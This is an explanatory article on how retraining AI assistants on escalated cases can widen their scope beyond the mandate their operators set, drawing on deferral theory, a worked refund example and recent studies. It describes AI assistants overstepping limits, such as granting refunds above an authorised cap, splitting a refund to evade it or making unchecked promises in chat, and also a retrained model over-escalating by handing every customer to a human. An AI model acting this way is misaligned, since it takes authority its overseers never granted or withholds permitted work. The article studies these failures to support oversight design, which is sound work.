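# Scope creep in AI assistants retrained on the cases they escalate

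## What an assistant's boundary is and how escalated cases become training data

Many companies use AI assistants for one narrow job, such as answering support requests or reviewing code, and have them hand a person the cases they should not decide. Developers can then improve the assistant by retraining it on the person's answers. A possible side effect is scope creep, where the assistant starts handling cases that nobody decided to give it.

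An assistant's mandate is what the people with the authority to set it have authorised the assistant to do. For example, a shop's head of support may let its support assistant refund up to $200 and require it to pass larger refunds to a member of staff. The operating boundary is the line between the cases the assistant actually handles itself and those it passes on or declines. Handing a case to a person is an escalation, which research papers often call deferral, and the escalation rate is the share of all cases that go to a person. Abstention is a broader term for declining to answer, whether or not the case is passed to anyone.

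An assistant's operating boundary can differ from its mandate. In its first month, the assistant may escalate a $120 refund because the customer's photo of a broken lamp is unclear. If retraining later enables it to settle such claims, its operating boundary has grown but remains inside the mandate, as the shop wanted. But if staff approve most of the refunds between $200 and $300 that reach them, and developers train the assistant on those approvals, it may begin to grant $260 refunds by itself. Its operating boundary has then grown beyond the mandate without anyone deciding to extend the mandate, which is what scope creep means. There is little direct evidence of this whole sequence in a single system, and most published work documents one step of it.

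Concern about scope creep predates language models. Scholars of technology use the term function creep, which commonly means the expansion of a system beyond its original purposes. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. HfG Karlsruhe's *function creep* summarises an essay by Arif Kornweitz, who thinks it is wrong to treat creep as a technical exception because developers build algorithmic systems to be multifunctional from the start.

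### Where the boundary can sit

The $200 limit can be set in a written policy, which a language-model assistant often receives as input along with the customer's message. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design at Keeta, a food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan, where an assistant handles refunds, compensation and cancellations in seven regions. Business owners there revise the operating procedures, tools and prompts on their own schedule. Retraining changes only the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. It doesn't rewrite the policy, but it can change how faithfully the model follows it. The Keeta team had not yet measured how well a deployed version follows a revision made after its training.

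Written limits also tend to be vague. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a review of 63 public documents on AI agents, found clear authority boundaries in 17 of them and partial ones in 38. Only 7 described escalation clearly. Readers could often tell that a boundary existed but not when it became binding. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise finds that who has authority in a workflow is often much less explicit than the outcome the user asks for. This vagueness matters for defining scope creep because nobody can show that an assistant has exceeded its mandate without knowing where that mandate ends.

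A permission enforced in software is firmer: the refund function rejects any amount above $200, whatever the model writes. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, give a formal version. They separate an agent's competence (what it can infer or plan) from its affordances (the actions its software makes expressible) and its authority (the effects that the surrounding system will permit), and they argue that a gain in competence does not by itself justify a gain in authority. In their design a monitor outside the agent's control works out the authority in force at time t as

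P(t) = P′(t) ∩ B

Here P′(t) is the set of effects proposed for that moment, and B is a ceiling the user fixed when granting permission. The symbol ∩ keeps only effects in both sets, so nothing the agent learns can take P(t) outside B. The proof requires, among other things, that every protected effect pass through the monitor and that the monitor not underestimate what an action will do. The shop's cap would fail if the assistant could tell a customer in chat that a $260 refund is approved, because that promise wouldn't pass through the refund function.

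The limit can also be an escalation rule, either a plain condition ("over $200, pass it on") or a threshold on a score. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) uses two thresholds on a classifier's confidence score. Software accepts the cases above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the ambiguous ones in between to people. Setting the thresholds involves a trade-off between accuracy and the cost of review. Retraining changes the scores but not the thresholds, so cases can move out of the middle band.

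Finally, the boundary can sit in the model's learned behaviour. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists handing a customer's ticket to a human among an agent's tools, alongside sending emails and updating records. Whether the model uses that tool depends on its weights, which training can change a lot quickly. Jiang and colleagues trained a working version of their assistant on 280 corrected decisions with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The resulting model handed customers to a human in the first turn. Its pass rate on simulated cases fell from 95.17% to 15.1%, while its rate of confirmed errors improved from 4.11% to 1.88%, because it made few decisions it could get wrong when conversations ended so early. The boundary shrank in this case, which is the opposite of scope creep, and the team caught the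 problem in testing. But the experiment shows that a few hundred examples can move the boundary without any new policy, permission or threshold, and that the shift can look like progress if only the error rate is measured.

Retraining the weights therefore changes learned behaviour directly and a threshold's effect indirectly, but it cannot change an enforced permission. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys newer agents that update their own memory, tools, skill libraries and workflow rules as well as their weights. In such a system, the policy text or the refund function could change too.

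### How a resolved escalation returns to the system

Researchers use the term "continual learning" for repeatedly updating a deployed system with data gathered during its use. A resolved escalation can feed back into the system in four main ways.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a comparatively small set of examples, which changes its weights. In the simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a reference answer. The Keeta team settled on a less direct method, self-distillation. The model first writes its own answer to a case. A frozen copy of the same model, which has also received a diagnosis and a verified correction, then assesses that answer piece by piece, and training moves the model towards the copy's assessment.

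A staff member who approves a $260 refund may be acting within their permissions, but if that approval is copied into the assistant's training set, it becomes an example of exceeding the assistant's mandate. Jiang and colleagues faced a similar problem in their Keeta work. Their early training sets appended whole human support conversations, or inserted human turns into the assistant's own, which risked introducing steps the assistant never took and facts only a human operator could know. Because human agents differ in their "operational permissions", the team now uses only their wording and keeps the assistant's original actions fixed. After launch, the assistant learns from its own confirmed failures, and a person approves each release. The Keeta work therefore documents the hazard and one way to avoid it, but is not a case of scope creep.

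Adding cases to a searchable knowledge base does not change the model's weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a store of documents before answering and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. *Help Without Being Asked* (Liu, He and Zhang, 2026) describes Vigil, an assistant on ByteDance's cloud platform that follows support chats after a human analyst has joined. When the analyst answers a question that Vigil could not, Vigil extracts the solution and stores it for later customers. From March 2025 to January 2026, it processed 131,433 support sessions and collected 272,325 entries from them and from documents shared in them. Its daily number of answers rose consistently during one month in mid-2025. In June 2025, after a host machine failed, engineers gave one customer a temporary workaround, which was to move the service manually to a reserved host. Later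 that day, Vigil offered the workaround to another customer before any analyst had stepped in.

This shows a person's answer widening an assistant's operating boundary in a live system. It is harder to tell whether any of that widening went beyond the mandate. A prompt classifies each message as within scope, out of scope or needing no help, and leaves matters such as complex subjective decisions to people, so new entries should widen only what Vigil can answer within its scope. In a sample of 300 sessions, about 81% of the deployed model's decisions on whether to answer were correct. Vigil also reviews its own entries and deletes or amends those that led to bad answers, but the review counts an answer as correct if the conversation moves on without further discussion of the topic.

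Resolved escalations also show how often the assistant would have been right, and an operator can use that record to adjust the threshold. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a procedure for doing this. Experts evaluate a fixed number of tasks, and the results determine how much the organisation may automate while still meeting its quality requirement. People handle the rest. With enough evaluations, the procedure finds the highest safe automation rate among the candidate rules, where "safe" means that the quality requirement is met. If the assistant would decide $900 refunds well, they qualify for automation unless somebody has excluded them beforehand.

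Meta has moved such a threshold in practice. Its RADAR system approves low-risk code changes automatically. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the company relaxed the risk-score cut-off from the 25th to the 50th percentile, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Engineers reverted the changes RADAR had reviewed at a third of the rate of other changes. This is somewhat reassuring, but RADAR's changes are selected for low risk, so they should be reverted less often anyway.

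Setting a threshold from reviewed cases also raises the problem of selective labels, where the correct answer is known only for some cases. The shop has a staff verdict on every refund the assistant escalated but none on those it granted on its own.

With a reward signal, the resolved case returns as a score. In reinforcement learning, a system tries an action and receives a score for the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The shop might score each conversation by whether it resolved the complaint. *RLVP* (2026) points out that rewards based on outcomes alone cannot express rules about the path, and that breaking those rules often raises the apparent success rate because shortcuts are faster. Granting $260 on the spot closes a complaint in a minute, while passing it to staff may leave the customer waiting until Monday. RLVP adds a penalty for forbidden steps to the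 outcome reward, which helps with the limits somebody has thought to write down as penalties.

### Competence escalations and mandate escalations

The assistant sends the unclear photo of the lamp and the $260 refund to the same member of staff for different reasons. It escalates the photo because it would probably get the answer wrong, which makes this a competence escalation. The refund is a mandate escalation, because the assistant is not allowed to decide it, however good its answer would be. Better training is a proper remedy for competence escalations. It does not remove the reason for a mandate escalation, because even perfectly predicting what the staff member would say does not give the assistant permission to decide.

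Practical advice can blur the line between mandate and competence escalations. OpenAI recommends bringing in a person after repeated failures and before high-risk actions such as "authorizing large refunds", but the second only "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". It does not specify whose confidence counts. If escalation ends when confidence grows, a mandate escalation is a temporary competence escalation. If the shop chose $200 only because it feared mistakes, a good record is a reason to raise the limit. But the shop may also want a named person to answer for large sums, and accuracy does not meet that need. Zhang and Zhang add that a good record does not establish that an agent will resist manipulation, and that the agent's own session often produces the record. They would let such evidence give the agent more authority below the ceiling but never raise the ceiling.

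The two kinds of case can look identical in the logs, where each appears as a request followed by a person's decision. Developers can keep mandate escalations out of a training set only if the system recorded the reason for the handover. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes that an agent declare a category when it abstains, such as insufficient evidence, policy conflict or authority boundary. The protocol also treats the abstention rate as an operational signal, because too many abstentions may point to missing tools or badly calibrated limits. Without the categories, an operator could mistake a working limit for a fault. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, distinguishes technical and emotional escalations, which an algorithm triggers, from those that a human initiates, but none of these labels marks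 a case that the AI had no authority to decide.

### Authorised expansion, creep and overstepping

Meta's new cut-off is an authorised expansion because the company chose it, recorded it and looked at the results. The shop's expansion would also be authorised if its head of support read through the approvals, raised the limit to $300 and then had the assistant retrained. In scope creep, the behaviour changes first and the mandate follows later or not at all. The underlying principle, according to Chen and colleagues, is that a locally successful update is evidence of usefulness and not permission for broader reuse. They also warn that repeated choices of this kind can accumulate into drift, and in the 683 papers they coded they found little evaluation of agents after learning had resumed.

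A deliberate decision to widen a system's boundary can still be a bad one. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners, one of whom recalled engineers extending the autonomy of an underwater vehicle without first repeating its controlled tests. The $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its kill switch. The engineers widened the boundary on purpose, so this was scope creep only if they lacked the authority to do so. The same question applies to retrained assistants, because the developer who assembles the training set may not be the manager who set the limit.

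Creep across retraining rounds also differs from overstepping within one task, such as splitting a $300 refund into two of $150 to get under the cap. An assistant can overstep without retraining, and the log of a single conversation may be enough to reveal it. Finding creep requires comparing the current version's decisions with the mandate and with earlier versions' decisions.

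## A worked model of why escalations shrink after retraining

Computer scientists study when a system should hand a case to a person under the name "learning to defer". Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the formulation on which much of the later work builds. Their system has two parts. A classifier, h, predicts the answer to a case x. A second function, the rejector r, equals 0 when the classifier should decide and 1 when a person should. Training looks for the pair with the lowest average loss:

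L(h, r) = E[ ℓ(x, y, h(x)) · 1{r(x) = 0} + ℓ_exp(x, y, m) · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here y is the correct answer, m is the person's answer, and E is the average over cases. The first term is the loss from the classifier's answer and counts only when the classifier decides. The second is the loss from asking the person, which can include the person's mistakes and the cost of their time.

In the simplest version, a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, whoever gives it, and asking a person adds a loss of c. Suppose the classifier is right with probability p and the person with probability q. The expected loss is 1 − p if the classifier decides alone and (1 − q) + c if it asks, so it should ask when p is below q − c. The person may be more accurate because they can see information the classifier lacks, such as records that privacy rules keep out of the training data.

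Mozannar and Sontag train a single model that treats "defer" as one more possible answer. On past cases where the person was right, training rewards both deferring and predicting the correct answer. A setting called α adjusts the balance between these two rewards, making the model more or less likely to defer. An engineer could therefore change which cases an assistant escalates by changing α, without editing any written policy.

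### The cost rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, use a simpler rule that is easy to work through by hand. They assume that a person always settles an escalated case correctly, at a fixed cost in labour. A wrong answer from the assistant costs R times as much. If the assistant is right with probability p, deciding alone has an expected cost of R(1 − p), measured in human reviews, and it should escalate when

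R(1 − p) > 1

or equivalently when p < 1 − 1/R. With R = 4, the assistant should escalate anything it has less than a 75% chance of getting right. This is the learning-to-defer rule with a person who never errs (q = 1) and a price of asking of c = 1/R.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold does as well, provided the assistant estimates p accurately. Overestimating p by some amount has the same effect as lowering the threshold by that amount. At R = 4, an assistant that overestimates p by ten percentage points keeps cases it has only a 65% chance of getting right. Actual language models follow the rule unevenly, and the thresholds implicit in their behaviour differ widely between models.

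### A week with 200 escalations

Suppose the shop from the previous section receives 1,000 requests a week and its assistant escalates 200 of them, 120 because it is uncertain and 80 because refunds above $200 need a person. Staff resolve all 200, and developers train the assistant on the staff's answers without recording why it escalated each case. Its accuracy on both groups rises from 0.60 to 0.90. These numbers are invented for illustration.

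With R = 4, the expected cost of deciding one of these cases alone was 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 before training, which is more than the cost of a review. After training it is 4 × 0.10 = 0.4, which is less. If the cost rule governs handovers and the $200 limit exists only in the assistant's instructions or habits, the assistant now handles all 200 cases, including the 80 outside its mandate. Retraining has then caused scope creep without anyone deciding to widen the mandate.

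The 200 weekly cases used to need 200 reviews and now need the equivalent of 80, which looks good on a cost report. Of the 120 reviews saved, 48 come from the 80 refunds that the assistant had no authority to decide. It should get about eight of these refunds wrong each week, but it had no authority to decide the other 72 either.

Before the retraining, the cost rule required the assistant to escalate the large refunds even without the limit, because the assistant was only 60% accurate. The shop could not tell from the logs whether the assistant was respecting the limit or was merely unsure. The limit made a difference only once the assistant was accurate enough that the cost rule no longer required it to escalate.

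The change can also be sudden. If accuracy had risen from 0.60 to 0.74, the rule would still have sent all 200 cases to staff, but at 0.76 it would have sent none. A real assistant's accuracy varies from case to case, so it would cross the threshold on some requests before others. Even so, several rounds of retraining with little change in escalations would be weak evidence that the next round will also bring little change.

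Setting a higher penalty for mistakes would not protect the limit indefinitely, because a sufficiently accurate assistant would still handle large refunds itself. To keep those refunds with staff, R would have to exceed 10 at 90% accuracy and 100 at 99%.

### The same week with an enforced limit or a recorded reason

Now suppose the refund function itself rejects anything above $200 and sends the request to staff. The retrained assistant takes over the 120 uncertain cases, and the 80 large refunds still reach a person.

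*LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) describes a sales assistant that has a limit of this kind and helps salespeople quote prices to business customers. Ordinary code checks whether a discount exceeds the 8% a salesperson may grant and whether the profit margin falls below 5%. If either is true, the case goes to a manager whatever the language models output. In a test on 1,512 simulated decisions, these rules sent 42.5% to the manager. The system settled 38.0% alone and passed the remaining 19.5% to the salesperson because its confidence was too low. The logs contained no hard-rule violations.

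LoMASA also guards against promises made in chat, which a cap on payments alone would not prevent. Code compares every number in an outgoing message with the values it has calculated, and a model checks replies for promises that go beyond the decision. None of 100 test messages failed either check. Liu and Du did not retrain the models, so they did not test the limit against an assistant that had learned from managers' approvals. But the code applies the limit regardless of the models' confidence, so higher confidence would not let them bypass it.

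The other fix is to record the reason for each handover and use it as a training label. For the 80 large refunds, the target answer becomes "pass to staff, above limit" instead of the staff member's approval. If the assistant learns this perfectly, the outcome is the same as with the software limit:

| Version of the week | Uncertain cases escalated | Large refunds escalated | Escalation rate | Cost in reviews |
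|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 120 | 80 | 20% | 200 |
| Retrained, reason missing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 80 |
| Retrained, limit in software | 0 | 80 | 8% | 128 |
| Retrained, reason learned perfectly | 0 | 80 | 8% | 128 |

Respecting the limit adds 48 reviews a week in this model, and the shop would need reasons outside the model to accept them. The table also provides a simple check. As long as the mix of requests stays the same, the escalation rate should not fall below 8%. The check can miss violations, though. If the assistant decided 40 large refunds itself but still sent 40 uncertain cases to staff, the rate would again be 8%.

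A learned label is weaker than a software limit. If the assistant followed the label 95% of the time, it would still decide four large refunds a week. The label can also be wrong. A $260 refund with a blurred photo has two reasons for escalation, and if the log has room for only one, the case may be recorded as "uncertain" and enter the training set with the staff member's approval attached.

Working out the reason afterwards takes effort. Jiang and colleagues describe inspecting two refund conversations at Keeta from 1 August 2026, which took 26 and 18.5 minutes. In one, the system suggested an order from the wrong merchant, the customer confirmed it, and the conversation ended in a transfer to a human agent before the assistant had checked the order the customer meant. A separate attribution step then determines whether such a case becomes training data.

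### How escalations choose the next training data

The retrained assistant in the second row of the table escalates nothing from this group, so staff produce no new answers for it to learn from, even though it gets about 20 of the 200 cases wrong each week. This is the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, where judges' past decisions hide some of the outcomes that a risk-assessment tool is supposed to predict.

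Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove how badly retraining on such data can go. In their example, a model has one adjustable number between 0 and some maximum B. The current model turns away a group that makes up nine-tenths of the population, so nobody learns how those people would have turned out. Training on everyone's outcomes would set the number to 0, but training on only the accepted tenth sets it to B. A single round of retraining produces the largest possible error, even though the population has not changed.

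In lending and bail, labels come from the cases the system accepts, whereas the shop's staff answer only the cases the assistant escalates. In both settings, the current version's decisions determine what the next version can learn. Suppose a new kind of fraud lowers the assistant's accuracy on large refunds to 70%. The expected cost of deciding alone is now 1.2, so the assistant should escalate these refunds again. But it still estimates its accuracy at 90% from old staff answers, and it gets no new answers to correct that estimate because it no longer escalates these cases.

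*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) shows the same trap in simulations built from real model outputs. For each question, a language model produces 20 answers, and the share that agree serves as its confidence. The system either accepts the most common answer or sends the question to an expert, and it learns the correct answer only from the expert. A greedy version treats the accuracy it has observed at each confidence level as the true accuracy. If the model's answers happen to be right in the first few reviews at one level, the system stops escalating at that level and receives no more labels, so it can't correct an estimate that was too high.

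Across 100 runs on one set of mathematics problems, the greedy version sent between 15% and 31% of questions to the expert. Counting a wrong answer as a loss of 1, its excess loss over 100,000 questions ranged from 11 to 10,658, compared with a system given the true accuracies from the start. Runs with fewer escalations generally had higher excess losses. Saketos and colleagues' own algorithm uses a cautious lower estimate of accuracy until it has enough reviews. Its average excess loss on the same problems was about 299, against 1,141 for the greedy version.

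Valdrighi and colleagues propose a related precaution, which is to assume the worst, within known limits, about unlabeled cases. The shop could also have staff review a random sample of the refunds the assistant settled alone.

### What the theory of online deferral proves and assumes

The algorithm from Saketos and colleagues belongs to a line of work on online deferral, where a system learns when to escalate while handling cases. The usual measure of success is regret, the extra loss compared with a well-informed benchmark. If regret grows more slowly than the number of cases T, the average extra loss per case shrinks towards zero.

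Saketos and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret grows roughly with √(KT), where K is the number of confidence levels. It grows only with the logarithm of T when the accuracy at each level is clearly above or below the point where escalation becomes worthwhile. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. The proofs assume that experts are always right, that the costs are known and that the language model stays fixed. Retraining breaks the last assumption, because after each update the old reviews describe a model no longer in use.

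Their model does include limited reviewer capacity. Escalated cases wait in a queue, each waiting case adds a cost, and the system factors in the delay it causes for later cases. In one simulation, they raised the waiting cost from 0.005 to 0.5 per case per round. With no improvement in the language model, the share of questions sent to the expert fell from 49.62% to 22.90%, and the accuracy of the answers fell from 91.27% to 81.06%.

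If a backlog at the shop doubles the cost of asking from 1 to 2, asking costs more than the untrained assistant's expected error cost of 1.6, so the assistant keeps all 200 cases. When the queue in Saketos and colleagues' model is full, the system cannot escalate and has to accept the language model's answer. That may be tolerable for an uncertain photo, but for an $800 refund it would mean that the assistant gains authority whenever the staff are busy.

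Reviewers' accuracy also varies over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's system estimates the reviewer's current reliability and adjusts which cases it defers. With simulated reviewers that followed the accuracy curves of three real image annotators, it was 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than standard learning to defer.

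Reviewer fatigue can also reduce escalation without any retraining. With R = 4, the shop's assistant should pass a case on when its accuracy is more than 25 percentage points below the reviewer's. If tired staff are right only 80% of the time, an assistant with 60% accuracy should keep the case. Mou and colleagues warn that taking over cases in this way can reduce human oversight if the model errs. They add that a system that rarely defers cannot detect when the reviewer has recovered.

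The mix of cases can affect reviewers' accuracy. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) reports a user study in which participants were less accurate on whichever type of case made up most of their queue. Most theory assumes that a person's accuracy does not depend on which cases the system sends them. If retraining removes the varied, uncertain requests and leaves staff with a long run of similar refunds, the quality of the next training labels may also change.

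*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets experts' reliability and availability change over time. The system learns only whether the action it chose was correct. The system's regret grows with T^(2/3), or with √T if one action is almost always clearly the best. The proofs require, among other things, that linear scoring rules suit the task.

To keep learning, their system sometimes picks at random from the available actions, which always include answering the case itself. Under the schedule used for the T^(2/3) result, it does this for one case in ten by the thousandth case. That is reasonable for sorting news articles, one of their test tasks, but an assistant that explored this way in a shop would occasionally approve or refuse a large refund at random.

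How much of the selective-label problem remains depends on which outcomes the system observes. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasts, where the true outcome arrives on every round whether or not the system asked an expert. Tomorrow's temperature, for example, becomes known regardless of who predicted it. The system can therefore keep checking its own predictions, although it stops getting direct data on an expert it no longer asks. Feedback on refunds is less complete, because a customer may complain about a wrongly refused refund, but few will report one they should not have received.

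### When the reviewers also supply the training labels

So far we have assumed that the person's answer is correct. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) examines what happens when it is not. In a closed pipeline, the people who take the escalated cases also provide the training labels, and there is no independent source of correct answers. The shop's arrangement is closed in this sense.

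Keswani and colleagues imagine two groups of cases and a set of reviewers, each biased against one of the groups. Each reviewer is right half the time on that group and always right on the other. Suppose 80% of reviewers are biased against the first group and 20% against the second. If the system starts by picking a reviewer at random, its decisions are 60% accurate for the first group and 90% accurate for the second. Training then treats the system's own answers as correct and gives more weight to whoever agrees with them. Keswani and colleagues prove that the accuracy gap between the groups does not shrink, however many of these updates the system makes.

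They propose starting with some knowledge of which reviewers suit which cases, such as whether a content moderator knows the dialect of a post. In a test with artificial data and reviewers, overall accuracy was 0.92 in one run with even fairly weak information of this kind, compared with about 0.60 without it. Real reviewers' biases would be less regular, but the proof does not depend on the test.

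For the shop, an accuracy of 0.90 therefore measures agreement with staff. If staff are right in 85% of cases, an assistant that agrees with them 90% of the time could be right in as few as 75%, which is the break-even point at R = 4. Removing errors and bias from the labels would not keep the assistant within its mandate, because a correct approval of a $260 refund would stay in the training set.

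### When falling escalation is what the operator wants

Escalations are supposed to fall after retraining. Keswani and colleagues describe the aim of a closed pipeline as "gradually shifting greater decision-making load onto the classifier". An assistant that asks about the same kind of blurred photo every week wastes staff time. The 120 uncertain cases in the example are a gain, because the burden of handling them falls from 120 reviews a week to the equivalent of 48.

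Liu and colleagues built Vigil, ByteDance's support assistant, for this purpose. Their setting has an advantage over the shop's. The analyst stays responsible for the customer's problem and can correct Vigil later in the same conversation, so Vigil can receive feedback on questions it answered as well as those it left alone. The feedback is incomplete because some dissatisfied customers carry on without commenting.

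The reply is sound for competence escalations if the operator also checks accuracy on the cases the assistant has taken over. It does not apply when escalations fall because the queue is full or staff are tired, since the assistant has not improved. It also does not apply to the 80 large refunds, which are mandate escalations.

### Whether these models contain a term for permission

The models differ in what they count as a reason to escalate and in what can prevent it:

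| Work | What discourages or prevents asking a person | What stops the model deciding alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag | Price of asking, person's errors | Expected cost of its errors |
| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | Labour cost | Expected cost of its errors |
| Saketos and colleagues | Price, waiting time, full queue | Expected cost of its errors |
| Dang and colleagues | Price, errors, absent experts | Expected cost of its errors |
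| Mou and colleagues | Reviewer's current unreliability | Expected cost of its errors |
| Liu and Du | High confidence, outside the hard rules | Low confidence, or a hard rule |

Only LoMASA has a condition that the models cannot meet by being accurate, and Liu and Du put it in code outside the models. Several of the others also have hard constraints, but these only limit access to people, since an expert can be absent or a queue can be full. The model is always allowed to answer.

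The mathematics could accommodate a mandate. One way is to remove the model's own answers from the list of available actions for certain cases, just as Dang and colleagues remove absent experts. Another is to add a charge u for deciding without authority, so that the assistant escalates when

R(1 − p) + u > 1

If u is greater than 1, the assistant escalates no matter how accurate it becomes, because the charge does not shrink as p rises. In Mozannar and Sontag's general loss, the penalty for the classifier's answer can already depend on the case, so the loss could include such a charge.

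Someone would still have to specify which cases carry the penalty. In learning to defer, each training record contains the case, the correct answer and the person's answer. Two shops with refund limits of $200 and $300 could have identical records for a $260 refund, and a system trained on those records alone would learn the same behaviour for both.

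## Experiments on training and the willingness to hand over

In the models above, an assistant escalates according to a formula. Unless somebody gives a language model such a formula, whether it escalates depends on its training and its prompt. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking language models questions they should decline to answer. Fewer experiments let the model hand the case to a person.

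### How eight models followed the cost rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, on records of real decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. After each prediction, the model saw it again and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

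Each case came with a hint about how predictable it was, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers compared cases with different hints to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This implicit threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. In the Qwen3.5 family, the smaller model had the lower threshold, at 56%, compared with 81% for the larger. According to their fitted lines, two other models would escalate more than half the time even at 100% accuracy.

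On a case with a 75% chance of success, GPT-5-mini would therefore usually act, while GPT-5-nano would usually escalate. An operator can change which cases an assistant escalates by replacing its model, even if the policy stays the same.

The models also misjudged their own accuracy. To estimate how accurate a model assumed it was, the researchers removed the hint and checked which stated accuracy would have produced the same escalation rate. The model overestimated its accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but only because its errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments.

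In a fifth dataset, models had to decide whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. The six models tested escalated between 68% and 98% of the cases, and removing the hint made little difference. This resembles a mandate escalation, which depends more on the kind of case than on the model's chance of being right. But nobody had told the models that such decisions were off limits, and their predictions were also fairly inaccurate on this dataset, so ordinary uncertainty may explain much of the result.

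### What prompting and fine-tuning changed

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to bring two of the models closer to the cost rule. They told the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, allowed them more reasoning before deciding, or did both. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the rule:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
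| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

More reasoning alone did not help Qwen3.5-9B. Its predictions became more accurate, but it also escalated less and acted on too many doubtful cases.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on responses that take the accuracy from the hint and use it to work through the cost rule. The examples covered hotels, loans and comments, with cost ratios R from 2 to 50. The model then made the right choice in all 300 test cases from the film dataset, which the researchers had kept out of training.

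Removing the hint from the hotel and loan cases lowered the share of correct choices from 100% to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, typically between 75% and 85%, and tended to set it too high. This rarely changed the decision at extreme values of R, but at R = 4 only 48% to 68% of choices were correct.

So the model had learned a procedure that it could apply to a new subject, provided someone told it the probability that it would judge a case correctly. A support assistant rarely receives that probability with a refund request. A spending limit should be easier to apply, since the amount is in the request, but this experiment did not test one.

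The training data also differed from the shop's, which consists of staff members' answers to cases the assistant escalated. The researchers instead calculated whether each case called for escalation and taught the model to reason its way to that conclusion. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning can teach an escalation rule, but not what happens to such a rule when the model is trained on staff members' answers.

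### Abstention across successive stages of training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examined how the stages that companies usually use to turn a raw language model into an assistant affect abstention. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. A good response points out the missing weight or asks for it. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Another language model judges whether it abstained, and those judgments were right for 88% of a hand-labelled sample.

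To separate the stages, the researchers used Tülu 3, a series of open models with a saved version from each stage. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, and the second was direct preference optimisation, the method that made the Keeta assistant hand over at once. The third was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which software checks outputs such as answers to mathematics problems and rewards correct ones.

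Abstention improved on most kinds of question during the first two stages and got worse after the third. The exception was questions with missing details, like the one about the dog, where abstention had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few such questions. They suggest that the third stage made abstention worse because its clear-cut reward too strongly influenced how the model handled uncertain questions. A model trained only on problems with checkable answers may be rewarded for guessing but never for saying "I don't know."

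In a separate comparison, two models fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, were on average 24% worse at abstaining than the ordinary instruction-tuned models they were built from. This figure covers the whole reasoning fine-tune, so it doesn't measure the drop in Tülu 3's third stage. Abstention declined even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were supposed to be strongest. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed flat or fell further.

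The reasoning text often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. An operator might use such text to find doubtful cases that an assistant has stopped escalating. But this would produce some false alarms, because counting the doubts as abstentions also flagged more questions the model should have answered.

### What later models show

Kirichenko and colleagues tested models that are now old, but several studies from 2026 found similar effects in newer ones. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six reasoning models, including versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1, with their instruction-tuned counterparts. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining relative to how well they answered, but rewarding efficient reasoning improved their abstention. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models photographs with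 instructions for a robot, some of which the robot could not or should not carry out as given. GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning settings.

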